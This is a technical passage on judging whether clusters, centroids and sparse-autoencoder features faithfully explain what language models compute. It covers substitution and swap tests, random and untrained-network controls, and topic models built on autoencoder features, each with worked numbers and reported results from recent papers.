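$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,\tilde p) = \tfrac12\sum_y p_y\log_2\frac{p_y}{m_y} + \tfrac12\sum_y \tilde p_y\log_2\frac{\tilde p_y}{m_y}, \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+\tilde p),$$

which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 when the two have no outcome in common.

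Comparing only how well the network predicts the actual next word can miss changes in the probabilities of other words. Suppose the original version gives "court" 50%, "judge" 40% and "film" 10%, and the substituted version gives "court" 50%, "judge" 10% and "film" 40%. If the next word is "court", both versions predict it equally well, even though the substituted version ranks "film" above "judge".

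The divergence also needs a reference point. One option is to replace every vector by the average of all vectors, giving probabilities $\bar p$, and to compute

$$S = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{JSD}(p,\tilde p)]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{JSD}(p,\bar p)]}.$$

If centroids cause an average divergence of 0.05 and the overall average causes 0.40, $S$ is 0.875. A score of 0 means the labels preserve no more of the output than a single constant vector would.

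The score usually rises with the number of clusters, so papers should report $K$ alongside it and measure it on new texts. Losing the distinction between "safe" and "not safe" would change the outputs of the later layer that uses it, which would show up in the score but not in the share of variance kept.

### Small transformers trained on nested brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on transformers small enough to study closely. The transformers learned to continue sequences of correctly nested brackets, such as "([]){}". There were 20 kinds of bracket, and the 200,000 training sequences nested them at most 10 levels deep.

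A bracket's structure is its pattern of opening and closing, ignoring the kinds, so "([])" and "{()}" have the same structure. Friedman and colleagues tested the transformers on three types of new sequence:

- seen structures, with different kinds of bracket from those in training
- unseen structures, split into sequences of up to 32 brackets and longer ones
- greater depths, in sequences with up to 20 levels

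In the test, the transformers had to choose the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least 10 positions back. They were perfect on new sequences like those in training, nearly perfect on unseen structures, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

Each transformer had two layers with one attention head per layer. The first head attended broadly, which let the transformer compute the nesting depth at each position. The second head used the depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

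An attention head computes a *query* vector for the position receiving information and a *key* vector for each position it could receive information from. A larger dot product between the query and a position's key gives that position more weight. Friedman and colleagues collected the second head's keys and queries on 1,000 training sequences and ran k-means on each set separately. Then they replaced every key and query with its nearest centroid, recalculated the attention and ran the rest of the transformer.

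They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attention patterns of the original and simplified models, and how often the two models made the same final prediction. On seen structures, the simplified model matched the original fairly well. On unseen structures and greater depths, the attention patterns diverged more and the predictions agreed less often. This difference held on average across three training runs.

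With 16 clusters, most query clusters correspond to a nesting depth, and the nearest key cluster usually has the same depth. This explanation of the head is partly right, but an analyst relying on it would underestimate how well the original model handles new structures. An analyst with only familiar sequences would not have seen this problem and would have accepted the clusters as a good account of the head.

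### Why the simplified version failed

The simplified keys and queries preserved coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer differences. On short sequences with unseen structures, the simplified head usually attended to a position an even number of places before the one the original head attended to.

The head needs more than depth to find the matching bracket. In the sequence "{}[()", the next closing bracket must be "]", but both "{" and "[" opened the first level, so the head must attend to the more recent one. In the original transformer, a key's direction mainly reflected depth and its length grew with position, which gives later brackets an advantage.

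Suppose the key of "{" is $(2,0)$, the key of "[" is $(3,0)$ and the query is $(4,0)$. The dot products are 8 and 12, and attention turns them into weights of

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+e^{12}} = 1.8\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{e^{12}}{e^{8}+e^{12}} = 98.2\%.$$

If both keys belong to the same cluster, the substitution makes each of them $(2.5,0)$. Both dot products are then 10, so each bracket gets half the weight. The cluster gives the correct depth, but the head can no longer distinguish the open bracket from the other one. This problem would be hard to detect in sequences where few brackets share a depth. Friedman and colleagues didn't measure how much of the failure these ties caused, though they note that the depth clusters don't explain the choice of the most recent bracket.

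Greater depths add a second problem. The centroids came from sequences with at most 10 levels, so a bracket at level 14 is assigned a centroid that describes shallower brackets. Friedman and colleagues expect that including deeper sequences in the clustering would help. But that may not be enough, since clustering can still discard a property that accounts for little variance.

They also clustered keys and queries in transformers that translate instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. They found no visible gap for instructions with a verb that appeared only in limited contexts during training, but a small, consistent gap for longer command sequences. So clustering doesn't always fail on unfamiliar data, and testing it on one kind of unfamiliar data can't replace testing it on another.

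Their experiments on computer code don't test clustering, because they reduced dimensions with singular value decomposition, a method closely related to PCA. Simplified transformers trained on Java matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. For one attention head, predictions of repeated words agreed 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on the other languages.

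Simplifying a network can also improve its performance. When Friedman and colleagues forced the bracket transformer's second head to put all its attention on its top-scoring position, the simplified version slightly outperformed the original at greater depths. A substitution test should therefore measure agreement with the original, including on its mistakes, rather than accuracy.

### Centroids the network may never produce

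A cluster's centroid may be unlike any vector the network produces. If replacing an embedding with its cluster's centroid changes the output, the cause may be the unusual input to the later layers rather than the information that clustering discarded.

Centroids tend to be shorter than the vectors they average. If the vectors in a large cluster all have length 1 and an average cosine of 0.25 with one another, the centroid has a length of only about 0.5. Many transformers rescale vectors before using them, which removes some of this difference in length, and an analyst can rescale the centroids too. But a centroid's direction can also be unusual.

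Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common ways of altering vectors produced values outside the network's natural range. They did not test k-means centroids, but their distinction between harmless and harmful cases applies to them. If the next layer multiplies a vector by $W$, and the change $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then

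$$W(h+v) = Wh,$$

so the change has no effect on the result. A change is harmful to the explanation if it activates a part of the network that natural vectors leave inactive.

To see how a centroid could do this, imagine a cluster whose vectors lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, centred on the origin. A later unit computes

$$\max(0,\; 0.5 - |h_1| - |h_2|).$$

On the circle, $|h_1|+|h_2|$ is at least 1, so the unit always outputs 0. At the centroid, $(0,0)$, it outputs 0.5, and a large weight after it can change the prediction. Replacing each vector with the centroid also erases its position on the circle, which may have mattered to the prediction. We can't tell from the changed prediction alone whether the unit's new output or the lost position caused it. Passing the test can also be misleading, because, as Grant and colleagues point out, a normally inactive pathway can produce the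 expected output.

One automatic check is likely to miss this problem. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags altered vectors by their Mahalanobis distance,

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the natural vectors and $\Sigma$ their covariance. If the circle contains all the data, its empty centre is $\mu$, so $D$ is 0 and the check treats the centroid as perfectly ordinary. The distance to the nearest real vector, which is 1 here, is more informative.

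### Swapping real vectors

Analysts can avoid using averages by inserting a real vector from another text. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) takes an ambiguous word's vector from one context, inserts it at the same word's position in another, and measures how far the predictions shift towards those of the first context. It does this in both directions at every layer.

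The same method can test clusters. For each text, the analyst makes one swap with a text from the same cluster and one with a text from another cluster, and compares the average divergence of the outputs. Some invented results show how to read the comparison:

| Swap within a cluster | Swap between clusters | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.30 | The output depends on the clusters and on little else in the vector. |
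| 0.15 | 0.30 | The clusters matter, but so do differences inside them. |
| 0.29 | 0.30 | The clusters say almost nothing about what matters here. |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | The output hardly depends on this vector. |

For next-word prediction, the second row is usually the best result topic clusters can achieve. Two reports about patent law may need different next words, so a swap within the cluster should change the output. That change would show that the network uses more than the cluster label, but it wouldn't rule out that the network distinguishes patent law from labour law.

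Vectors from different clusters also tend to be farther apart, so swapping one for the other usually makes a bigger change. The analyst should compare within-cluster and between-cluster pairs that have the same distance $\lVert h-h'\rVert$, which are easiest to find near cluster borders.

Swaps still leave some doubt about validity. Each vector is real, but the network may never have combined it with the surrounding ones. A small effect is also ambiguous, because attention can recover the same information from other positions. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) notes that replacing a whole vector can show where important information is, but not which feature of the vector matters.

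### Changes of equal size

The effect of a substitution also needs comparing with the effect of an arbitrary change of the same size. If the centroid $c$ replaces $h$, the comparison vector is

$$h_{\text{random}} = h + \lVert c-h\rVert\, u,$$

where $u$ is a random direction of length 1. If both changes disturb the output equally, the centroid removed nothing of special importance. If the centroid disturbs it more, it probably removed something the network uses, or reached an unusual state.

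A random direction is a weak baseline, though. In 768 dimensions, its cosine with any fixed direction typically has a magnitude of about 0.04, so it barely changes any one property. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse* (2024) reports that one study found that the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders disturbed a language model more than random changes of the same size, but that the difference disappeared in follow-up work that used another kind of direction for comparison.

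Better controls use directions that occur in real vectors. An analyst can add the difference between two randomly chosen real vectors, rescaled to the same length as the tested direction. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) compares its chosen directions with other learned directions of equal size that are inactive in the text. These controls test whether the particular distinction matters, beyond the network's general response to meaningful directions.

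A test should also measure unwanted effects, because a cluster direction that changes everything would pass a test that measured only the intended output. For Llama 3.1 8B, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) changed one concept into another and applied the same change to questions about a third concept that the model had answered correctly. The main method scored 0.56 for its intended effect but spoiled 21% of those unrelated answers. A simpler method that averaged inputs spoiled 6% but scored 0.16 for its intended effect.

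### Interventions on centroids and clusters in 2026

Some recent experiments have intervened directly on group averages. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct represents the entropy of its next-token predictions. It divided the entropies into 20 ranges, computed a centroid for each and pushed the model's vectors towards these centroids in layers 4 to 20.

The centroids covered a range of 0.93 nats, a unit of entropy, but the model's output entropy changed by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 in web text. If the centroids controlled output entropy, each step along them should have changed it by about the size of that step. Centroids for surprise, a measure of how improbable a token was, did have an effect of roughly the expected size. The vectors therefore contained organised information about output entropy but had almost no influence on it. The test used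 only eight texts of each kind, but the contrast is large.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for groups of learned directions that form a simplex. The evidence from prediction agreed with the evidence from interventions in only one group. That group's corners seemed to correspond to first, second and third person. Steering between the first- and third-person corners reached accuracies of 0.667 and 0.429. The second-person corner was doubtful because the evaluator correctly identified its typical content only 7% of the time, even in unaltered text.

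Clusters of outputs can be tested in the same way. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) groups possible continuations of a text, strengthens or weakens the features associated with a group, and measures whether the model's scores move towards that group's continuations. It first subtracts the average score, so a rise in all scores doesn't count as success. This is a test of agreement in Madsen and colleagues' sense, because the cluster predicts the direction of the change.

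### Subtracting a cluster from a classifier's vector

Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, use clusters to explain individual predictions. They cluster a network's vectors with the hierarchical method that Dalvi and colleagues used on BERT. For a new text, they find the tokens that most influenced the prediction and present the clusters those tokens belong to as the explanation. In 44 of 50 test cases, annotators said the clusters helped them understand the prediction, which is evidence of plausibility.

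To test faithfulness, they used versions of RoBERTa trained for three classification tasks. They subtracted the average vector of the most important cluster from the last-layer vector that RoBERTa uses to classify the text, then ran the classification. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

| Task | Original accuracy | After subtracting the cluster | After subtracting random vectors | Decisions changed by the cluster | Decisions changed by random vectors |
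|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.3% | 55.9% | 96.1% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxicity | 91.6% | 51.8% | 91.9% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Inference between sentences | 87.7% | 82.1% | 88.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

Yu and colleagues' test subtracts the centroid and leaves the residual, $h - c$, whereas the substitution test keeps only the centroid. Their results suggest that the residual alone is not enough to classify sentiment or toxicity, though the network doesn't normally produce such vectors.

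The evidence for the individual clusters is weaker. In the sentiment version of RoBERTa, 95% of the last-layer clusters consisted almost entirely of either positive or negative reviews. A cluster about praise for actors and one about surprising plots could both have averages that point strongly towards "positive", so subtracting either average might flip the decision. The explanation would then be right that the review counted as positive, but the topic it gave as the reason would be arbitrary. Subtracting the average of another cluster in the same class, scaled to the same length, would test this. A random vector would not work as the control because it is nearly at right angles to the difference between the classes.

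### Retraining a network to use discrete codes

Instead of testing clusters on a finished network, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, changed the network so that it computes with discrete codes. They inserted a codebook, a list of typically 10,000 learned vectors, into its layers. When a layer produces a vector $a$, the codebook finds the $k$ codes with the highest cosine similarity to $a$ and passes on their sum:

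$$a \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_{i \in S} c_i,$$

where $S$ contains the $k$ chosen codes. The network and the codebook then train together. One part of the loss rewards good next-token predictions, and another keeps the codes close to the vectors they replace.

With $k = 1$, a codebook works like a cluster label and passes on at most 14 bits. With $k = 8$, it can pass on 91 bits because so many combinations of codes are possible. The largest network had 24 layers of 16 attention heads, each with its own codebook, so together they could transmit about 35,000 bits per token at $k = 8$. The codes limited what each head could add to the running vector that collects the layers' results, but the vector itself remained continuous.

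The retraining made a large difference. These are the next-token accuracies on Wikipedia text for a network with 410 million parameters:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No codebooks | 50.5% |
| Network and codebooks trained together | 46.2% |
| Network frozen, codebooks trained to predict | 31.2% |
| Network frozen, codebooks trained only to reconstruct vectors | 28.4% |

The last row is closest to ordinary clustering, which also leaves the network unchanged and is designed to keep vectors near their replacements. Codes close to the vectors can evidently lose much of the information the network needs. The table doesn't give a fair score for k-means itself, because Tamkin and colleagues did not fully tune each version.

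They also tested whether individual codes control the output. A small transformer was trained on sequences from an artificial process with 100 states, and some of its codes became active in particular states. Replacing these codes in the feed-forward layers with another state's codes shifted the next-token probabilities almost entirely to those of the new state. In the Wikipedia network, activating codes associated with football raised the share of generated texts about football from 7.5% to as much as 95%.

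States that shared a code tended to have similar next-token probabilities. The retrained transformer had merged states that it didn't have to distinguish to predict the next token. k-means instead merges vectors that lie close together, whether or not later layers use the difference between them.

The codes satisfy nativeness, and the retrained network has learned to handle them, but they explain that network rather than the original. In the 100-state experiment, the original transformer generated valid transitions 96.8% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the version with the clearest codes. On Wikipedia text, the retrained network was about as accurate as an ordinary network less than half its size, with 160 million parameters. Even similar accuracy wouldn't prove that retraining had preserved the original computation. Claims about the original network need a separate test, such as making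 matching interventions in both networks and comparing the effects.

### Untrained networks and other controls

Readable groups can appear without any learned computation. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each autoencoder feature from example texts, then scored how well the description identified where the feature was active.

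In the larger models, trained and random networks often had similar scores. The scores fell to about chance only when Heap and colleagues gave a token a new random vector each time it occurred. A random network still gives related vectors to different occurrences of the same word, which is enough to form simple, easily described features.

One measure, the range of tokens a feature responds to, did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, this range was wider in later layers, but in random networks the features mostly remained tied to one or a few tokens. Word entropy allows a similar check on clusters.

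One random version kept the trained lookup table and output matrix and replaced everything between them with random weights. This resembles another useful control, static word vectors such as Word2Vec's. If clusters of static vectors group the texts the same way as clusters from layer 20 do, there is no evidence that the first 20 layers contributed to the topics.

An untrained network can't serve as the control in a substitution test that measures prediction quality. Heap and colleagues note that its predictions are very poor with or without the substitution, so preserving them is uninformative. A better control keeps the trained network and changes only the grouping. The analyst can group the texts by static word vectors or by an untrained copy's clusters, compute each group's centroid from the trained network's vectors, and run the substitution. If these centroids preserve the output as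 well as the centroids of the network's own clusters do, the test has not shown that those clusters are any better than groups based on vocabulary.

The lowest baseline comes from shuffling the labels among the texts while keeping the cluster sizes the same. A shuffled group of 1,000 texts is a random sample, so its centroid is very close to the average of all vectors. Beating this baseline shows that the clusters preserve something the output depends on, but that could be the texts' source or length rather than their subject.

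Interventions need random controls too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values. These scored 0.73 at making targeted changes to a model's output, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence for a particular set of directions or clusters unless a random alternative does worse.

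Controls should also match on ordinary properties such as position. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) divided reasoning sentences from the model gpt-oss-20b into 12 k-means clusters and studied which ones became more common when the model committed to an action. It compared those sentences with others at matching positions in the same decisions, because early and late sentences could differ for other reasons. It identified the clusters by number instead of treating them as categories of meaning, which was sensible because the same clusters became more common whether the model's action improved or got worse.

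### A checklist for claims about a network

The cheapest tests come first, and each allows a somewhat stronger claim.

1. Cluster the vectors of an untrained copy and static word vectors. If their clusters group the texts in the same way, claim only that the topics describe the texts. If they differ, claim that training or context affects which texts lie close together.
2. Replace vectors by centroids on new texts of a familiar kind. If the output stays close to the original and shuffled labels do much worse, claim that the labels preserve most of what this output needs on such texts. If the output changes a lot, claim nothing yet, since the centroids may be the problem.
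3. Swap real vectors within clusters. If the output changes more than it does under small random changes, the network uses information that the labels omit. If it hardly changes but the centroids failed, the averaging probably caused the failure.
4. Swap real vectors between clusters, matching the distances. If this changes the output more than swaps within clusters do, claim that the output depends on a difference between the clusters. If it doesn't, the division may still be useful for describing the texts, but there is no evidence that the network uses it here.
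5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with groups based on static word vectors. If the network's own clusters do better, claim that they describe its behaviour better than vocabulary alone.
6. Repeat the tests on unfamiliar texts, such as another source, language or length. If the results hold, extend the claim to those texts. If they fail, name the kind of text for which the clusters work.
7. Change the texts so that competing names predict different outcomes, for example by removing the dashes from a billing complaint. Only if the results follow the subject, and not the dashes, can the analyst claim that the network sends messages to the fast queue because they are about billing.

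## Methods that keep several features per vector

Clustering summarises each text with a single label. Other methods, most of which build on the sparse autoencoder, assign several features to each vector, so they can record both that a text is about vaccines and that it is negated.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder does this by way of a long list of activations, nearly all of them zero. For a vector $h$, the two steps are

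$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(E h + b), \qquad \hat h = W a + b'.$$

The encoder matrix $E$ gives one activation per feature, and ReLU sets negative activations to zero. Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies the directions by their activations and adds them up. There are usually more features than dimensions. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets $b$ and $b'$ to minimise

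$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k a_k .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes weak activations to zero. The columns of $W$ need a fixed length, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty with tiny activations and long columns. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only the $k$ largest activations. This reconstructed vectors better than the penalty did with the same number of active features.

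Four features are enough to describe the earlier sentences about vaccines and bridges: vaccine $(1,0)$, bridge $(-1,0)$, plain $(0,1)$ and negated $(0,-1)$. "The vaccine is not safe" has the vector $(10,-1)$, so its description is "vaccine 10, negated 1".

The description can still lose the negation. With these directions, the best activations under the penalty are $\lambda/2$ below the true values, so for $\lambda = 0.5$ they are 9.75 and 0.75. The activation for negation is zero if $\lambda$ is 2 or more, or if the analyst allows only one active feature. Like PCA and k-means, these methods can therefore discard small but important properties.

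The penalty also makes the objective slightly favour one feature per combination, as clustering does. A single feature pointing at $(10,-1)$ needs an activation of only $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$, while the two separate features need 11 in total. Separate features work better when there are too many combinations for each to have its own feature in the available list.

### k-means as a special case

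Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, show how to restrict an autoencoder until it becomes k-means. Exactly one entry of $a$ is active, its value is always 1, and it belongs to the centroid nearest to $h$. The columns of $W$ are the centroids, and there is no penalty or offset. The reconstruction $\hat h$ is then the nearest centroid, and the total error is

$$\sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat h_i\rVert^2 = \sum_i \min_c \lVert h_i - c\rVert^2,$$

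the quantity that k-means minimises.

A sparse autoencoder relaxes k-means in two ways, by letting several entries be active and by letting their values vary. The second changes the result even when only one entry is active. A feature with the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ reproduces both $(4,3)$ and $(8,6)$ exactly, with activations of 5 and 10. If k-means put these vectors in one cluster, it would replace both with their mean, $(6, 4.5)$.

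Budd and colleagues also describe the most accurate autoencoder of this general kind, which would divide the space into regions, as k-means does, and run a separate PCA in each. On 100 points from three clusters in a plane, sparse autoencoders had a lower error than k-means but a higher one than k-means with local PCA. The local version is harder to interpret, because its first coordinate could mean negation in one region and sentence length in another. A sparse autoencoder uses the same directions everywhere, so one direction can mean negation in text about vaccines and in text about bridges.

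### How many combinations the features allow

With $M$ features of which $k$ are active, the number of possible combinations is

$$\binom{M}{k} = \frac{M!}{k!\,(M-k)!}.$$

The last row of the table uses the sizes of an autoencoder that Girrbach and Akata trained on embeddings of 480 million passages from Wikipedia and the web.

| Description of a text | Possibilities | Most bits it can carry |
|---|---|---|
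| One of 10 clusters | 10 | 3.3 |
| 3 of 10 features | 120 | 6.9 |
| One of 49,152 clusters | 49,152 | 15.6 |
| 32 of 49,152 features | about $5 \times 10^{114}$ | 381 |

A clustering would need about $5 \times 10^{114}$ clusters to match the last row, by the same arithmetic as for independent yes-or-no properties. The activation strengths can carry further information.

These figures are upper limits, and correlated or rare features carry less information. Even 381 bits is far below the 6,144 bits of a 768-number vector rounded to 8 bits per number, and none of the 381 will be about negation unless some feature responds to it.

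### A topic model for embeddings

Girrbach and Akata argue that sparse autoencoders are topic models. They start with the continuous topic model, which generates embeddings through steps that correspond to those LDA uses to generate documents.

| Step | LDA | Continuous topic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw a topic mixture $\theta$ from a Dirichlet distribution | The same |
| 2 | Draw the number of words | Draw the number of contributions, $\rho$ on average |
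| 3 | Draw a topic from $\theta$ for each word | Draw a topic from $\theta$ for each contribution |
| 4 | Draw a word from the topic's distribution | Draw a direction close to the topic's direction $\mu_k$, and a positive strength |
| 5 | Count the words | Multiply each direction by its strength, add them all up and add noise |

In both models, the expected result is a sum over topics weighted by the shares in $\theta$. But a "contribution" is an imagined piece of the embedding rather than a word of the text, and the model has no vocabulary.

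To get from this recipe to the autoencoder, Girrbach and Akata make three assumptions.

1. **Every contribution from a topic points exactly in that topic's direction.** Only the total strength $a_k$ of each topic then matters, and the embedding is $h = \sum_k a_k \mu_k + \varepsilon = Wa + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$ per dimension. This is the decoder without its offset.
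2. **There are very many contributions, and each is very small.** The strengths come from a gamma distribution, a standard distribution for positive numbers, with shape $\alpha_0$ and rate $r$. As $\rho$ grows and $\alpha_0$ shrinks, their product approaches a constant $\kappa$. The total $a_k$ then follows a gamma distribution with shape $\kappa\theta_k$ and rate $r$.
3. **Given the mixture, the topics' totals are independent.** The overall strength $s = \sum_k a_k$ then follows a gamma distribution with shape $\kappa$, and the shares $a_k/s$ follow a Dirichlet distribution centred on $\theta$.

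For large $\kappa$, the shares lie close to $\theta$, so Girrbach and Akata set $a = s\theta$. The most probable $s$ and $\theta$ for a given embedding are the ones that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert h - Wa\rVert^2 + r s + (1-\kappa)\log s + \sum_k (1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k .$$

The first term comes from the noise, and the others come from the distributions of $s$ and $\theta$. With $\kappa = 1$ and every $\alpha_k = 1$, the two logarithmic terms vanish. Since $s$ is the sum of the activations, multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ leaves

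$$\lVert h - Wa\rVert^2 + 2\sigma^2 r \sum_k a_k,$$

which is the autoencoder's objective with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2 r$. Girrbach and Akata give a similar but more approximate argument for autoencoders that fix the number of active features.

A weak point of the derivation is that it needs a large $\kappa$ to replace the shares by $\theta$ but then sets $\kappa$ to 1. In a document with two equal topics, the first topic's share of the activations has a standard deviation of 0.05 around one half when $\kappa = 100$, but 0.35 when $\kappa = 1$. With $\kappa = 1$, the activations could therefore easily suggest that the document is almost entirely about one topic. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that activation strengths don't always match a topic's importance.

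Another premise of the argument is that embeddings are sums of topic directions. If they are, training a sparse autoencoder is a sensible way to find those directions. But the "topics" can be anything that changes the embeddings, and Girrbach and Akata expect them to include sentiment, document length and style.

### Merging the features brings back part of the loss

Thousands of features are too many to read, and they have no words attached. Girrbach and Akata therefore add two steps after training. They first fit a word distribution for each feature, so that the features active in a document predict its words. They then average the word vectors of each feature's most probable words and use k-means to group the features by these averages.

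Here k-means groups features instead of documents, so a document keeps its mixture of topics. Suppose a post is 30% about hockey trades, 20% about hockey injuries and 50% about salaries. If k-means merges the two hockey features, the post has a less precise mixture of half hockey and half salaries.

The differences between merged features disappear from the topic list. In the reported tests, 3,072 features are merged into as few as 50 topics, an average of about 61 features per topic. Because the method groups features by words, it would probably merge features for angry and pleased reviews about noise, even if the encoder keeps them far apart. The analyst can still look up the original features behind a topic.

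Girrbach and Akata compared the method with eight neural topic models on newsgroup posts, film reviews, restaurant reviews, news stories and tweets. A language model, Phi-4, tried to find intruder words and rated from 0 to 100 how well topic words went together. Random guessing would find the intruder 17% of the time. The table shows averages over the five collections.

| Method | Intruder found, 50 topics | Rating, 50 topics | Intruder found, 500 topics | Rating, 500 topics |
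|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged autoencoder features | 54% | 77 | 40% | 71 |
| CombinedTM | 41% | 70 | 32% | 51 |
| TSCTM, designed for short texts | 45% | 70 | 22% | 18 |

The merged features lead in every column, but the averages partly reflect failures of the other models. CombinedTM's intruder score on tweets was no better than chance. Without the tweets, CombinedTM averaged 47% at 50 topics, compared with 54% for the merged features. CombinedTM did better than the merged features on newsgroup posts when the number of topics was 200 or more.

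Phi-4 also judged whether a topic assigned to a document was relevant to it. It rated 38% of the merged features' assignments as relevant, compared with 29% for the best competing method. The topic mixtures are therefore less convincing than the word lists, though some of the topics may be too broad for Phi-4 to recognise.

### Topic models with features in place of words

The embeddings in those tests came from a separate encoder. *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025) instead takes features from inside a language model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. It uses an existing autoencoder for the model's layer 10, whose roughly 16,000 features already have written descriptions.

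Their mechanistic topic models count features as LDA counts words. For document $d$ and feature $i$, the count is

$$c_{d,i} = \sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\!\left[a_i(h_{d,j}) > q_i\right],$$

where $h_{d,j}$ is the vector of the document's $j$-th token. The threshold $q_i$ lies above 80% of the feature's nonzero activations, so only strong ones count. If a feature is strongly active on seven tokens, it counts as a "word" that occurs seven times. Ordinary LDA then produces topics, which are now distributions over features. Two other versions adapt BERTopic and a neural topic model.

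Before the features are counted, a language model removes those that look irrelevant to topics, such as low-level grammatical ones. This makes the topics easier to read, but they then leave out distinctions Gemma may rely on to predict words.

LDA and the feature-based version both find the religious theme in Phillis Wheatley's poem "On Being Brought from Africa to America". LDA's other main topics for the poem are broad poetic ones, while the feature-based version adds a topic on race and cultural identity and one on history and civic life.

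Coherence scores based on word counts don't work for comparing lists of words with lists of feature descriptions. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4.1 a document and the main topics from two models, and asked which set described the document better. They ran 2,800 comparisons for each of eight collections, once with the raw lists and once with one-sentence summaries. The feature-based models beat their word-based counterparts in 42 of 48 matchups. Their average lead was largest on short emotional comments, poems and stories, where it corresponds to a win rate of about 75%. On summaries of US bills, all three word-based models won when the comparison used raw lists, probably because legal keywords are more specific than the feature descriptions.

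Rankings from 68 human participants on two collections agreed well with GPT-4.1's (correlations of 0.76 to 0.95). On the bills and Wikipedia articles, feature-based LDA often found subjects similar to those found by ordinary LDA, and over 70% of its topics had a correlation of at least 0.5 across documents with an ordinary LDA topic. Almost none of its topics reached that level on the poems and emotional comments.

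### Testing these topics by steering

Because the features are directions inside Gemma, Zheng and colleagues can also intervene on a topic. They add up the topic's feature directions, weighted by importance, and scale the sum to length one. As Gemma generates text, they replace the component of its vector along this direction with a chosen amount.

For each topic, a judge picked the most fitting text from equal numbers of steered and unsteered ones. It picked a steered text 84% to 99% of the time, depending on the collection, where chance would give 50%. But strong steering damaged the writing. Perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the original model, rose from about 6 to between 7.5 and 9 at a medium strength and between 11 and 20 at the highest. Zheng and colleagues describe the steered texts' perplexity as close to normal, which is fair only for weak steering.

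A second test is more informative about Gemma. When Zheng and colleagues removed a topic's direction and put nothing back, Gemma gave documents on that topic lower probabilities than other documents. Putting back a large amount of it reversed this. Directions that combined all of a topic's features had a bigger effect than those built from its top one, five or ten. The comparison with other documents matters because general damage to Gemma would affect both groups. The topic directions therefore influence predictions, but the test can't establish that their descriptions are accurate.

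### Readable features and useful features

In *Beyond Top Words*, Joh and Yu (2026) asked whether the features that are easiest to describe are also the best for estimating topic mixtures. They trained many autoencoders on document embeddings from three collections, varying the number of features and how many were active per document.

Joh and Yu tested readability by having one language model describe each feature in 4 to 10 words. Using only this description, a second model predicted whether the feature would be active in each of 60 documents, half of which activated it. The feature's score was the F1 of these predictions, which combines the share of active documents the model identified with the share of its positive predictions that were correct. To test usefulness, they ran LDA on the features and compared each document's largest topic with its known category.

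The best setting differed between the two tests. On newsgroup posts, with 2,048 features, raising the number of active features per document from 8 to 32 cut the share of features with a readability score of at least 0.80 from 35% to 14%, but raised the share of posts in the right category from 56% to 66%. Keeping only the readable features generally made the mixtures worse, more so with stricter cut-offs.

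Their topic model, MonoTM, therefore handles the two tasks separately. It estimates the mixtures $\theta$ with LDA on all features of one autoencoder. It then holds them fixed and looks for the readable features, usually from a second autoencoder, that best fit each topic. If $c_{d,f}$ is the activation of feature $f$ in document $d$ multiplied by the feature's readability score, it chooses the topic descriptions $\beta$ to maximise

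$$\sum_{d}\sum_{f} c_{d,f}\,\log\Bigl(\sum_t \theta_{d,t}\,\beta_{t,f}\Bigr).$$

A feature gets a large weight in a topic's description if it is active mainly in documents with a large share of that topic. For a newsgroup topic about general politics, word lists led to the name "Gun rights". MonoTM's features led to "American culture wars", which also covers the posts on sexuality and civil liberties.

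These are the micro-F1 scores for the mixtures. For the first two collections, the score is the share of documents put in the right category, but Reuters articles can have several categories.

| Method | 20 Newsgroups | Web of Science | Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA on autoencoder features | 0.677 | 0.575 | 0.319 |
| CombinedTM | 0.493 | 0.551 | 0.240 |
| Semantic Signal Separation | 0.458 | 0.423 | 0.151 |
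| LDA on words | 0.367 | 0.515 | 0.345 |

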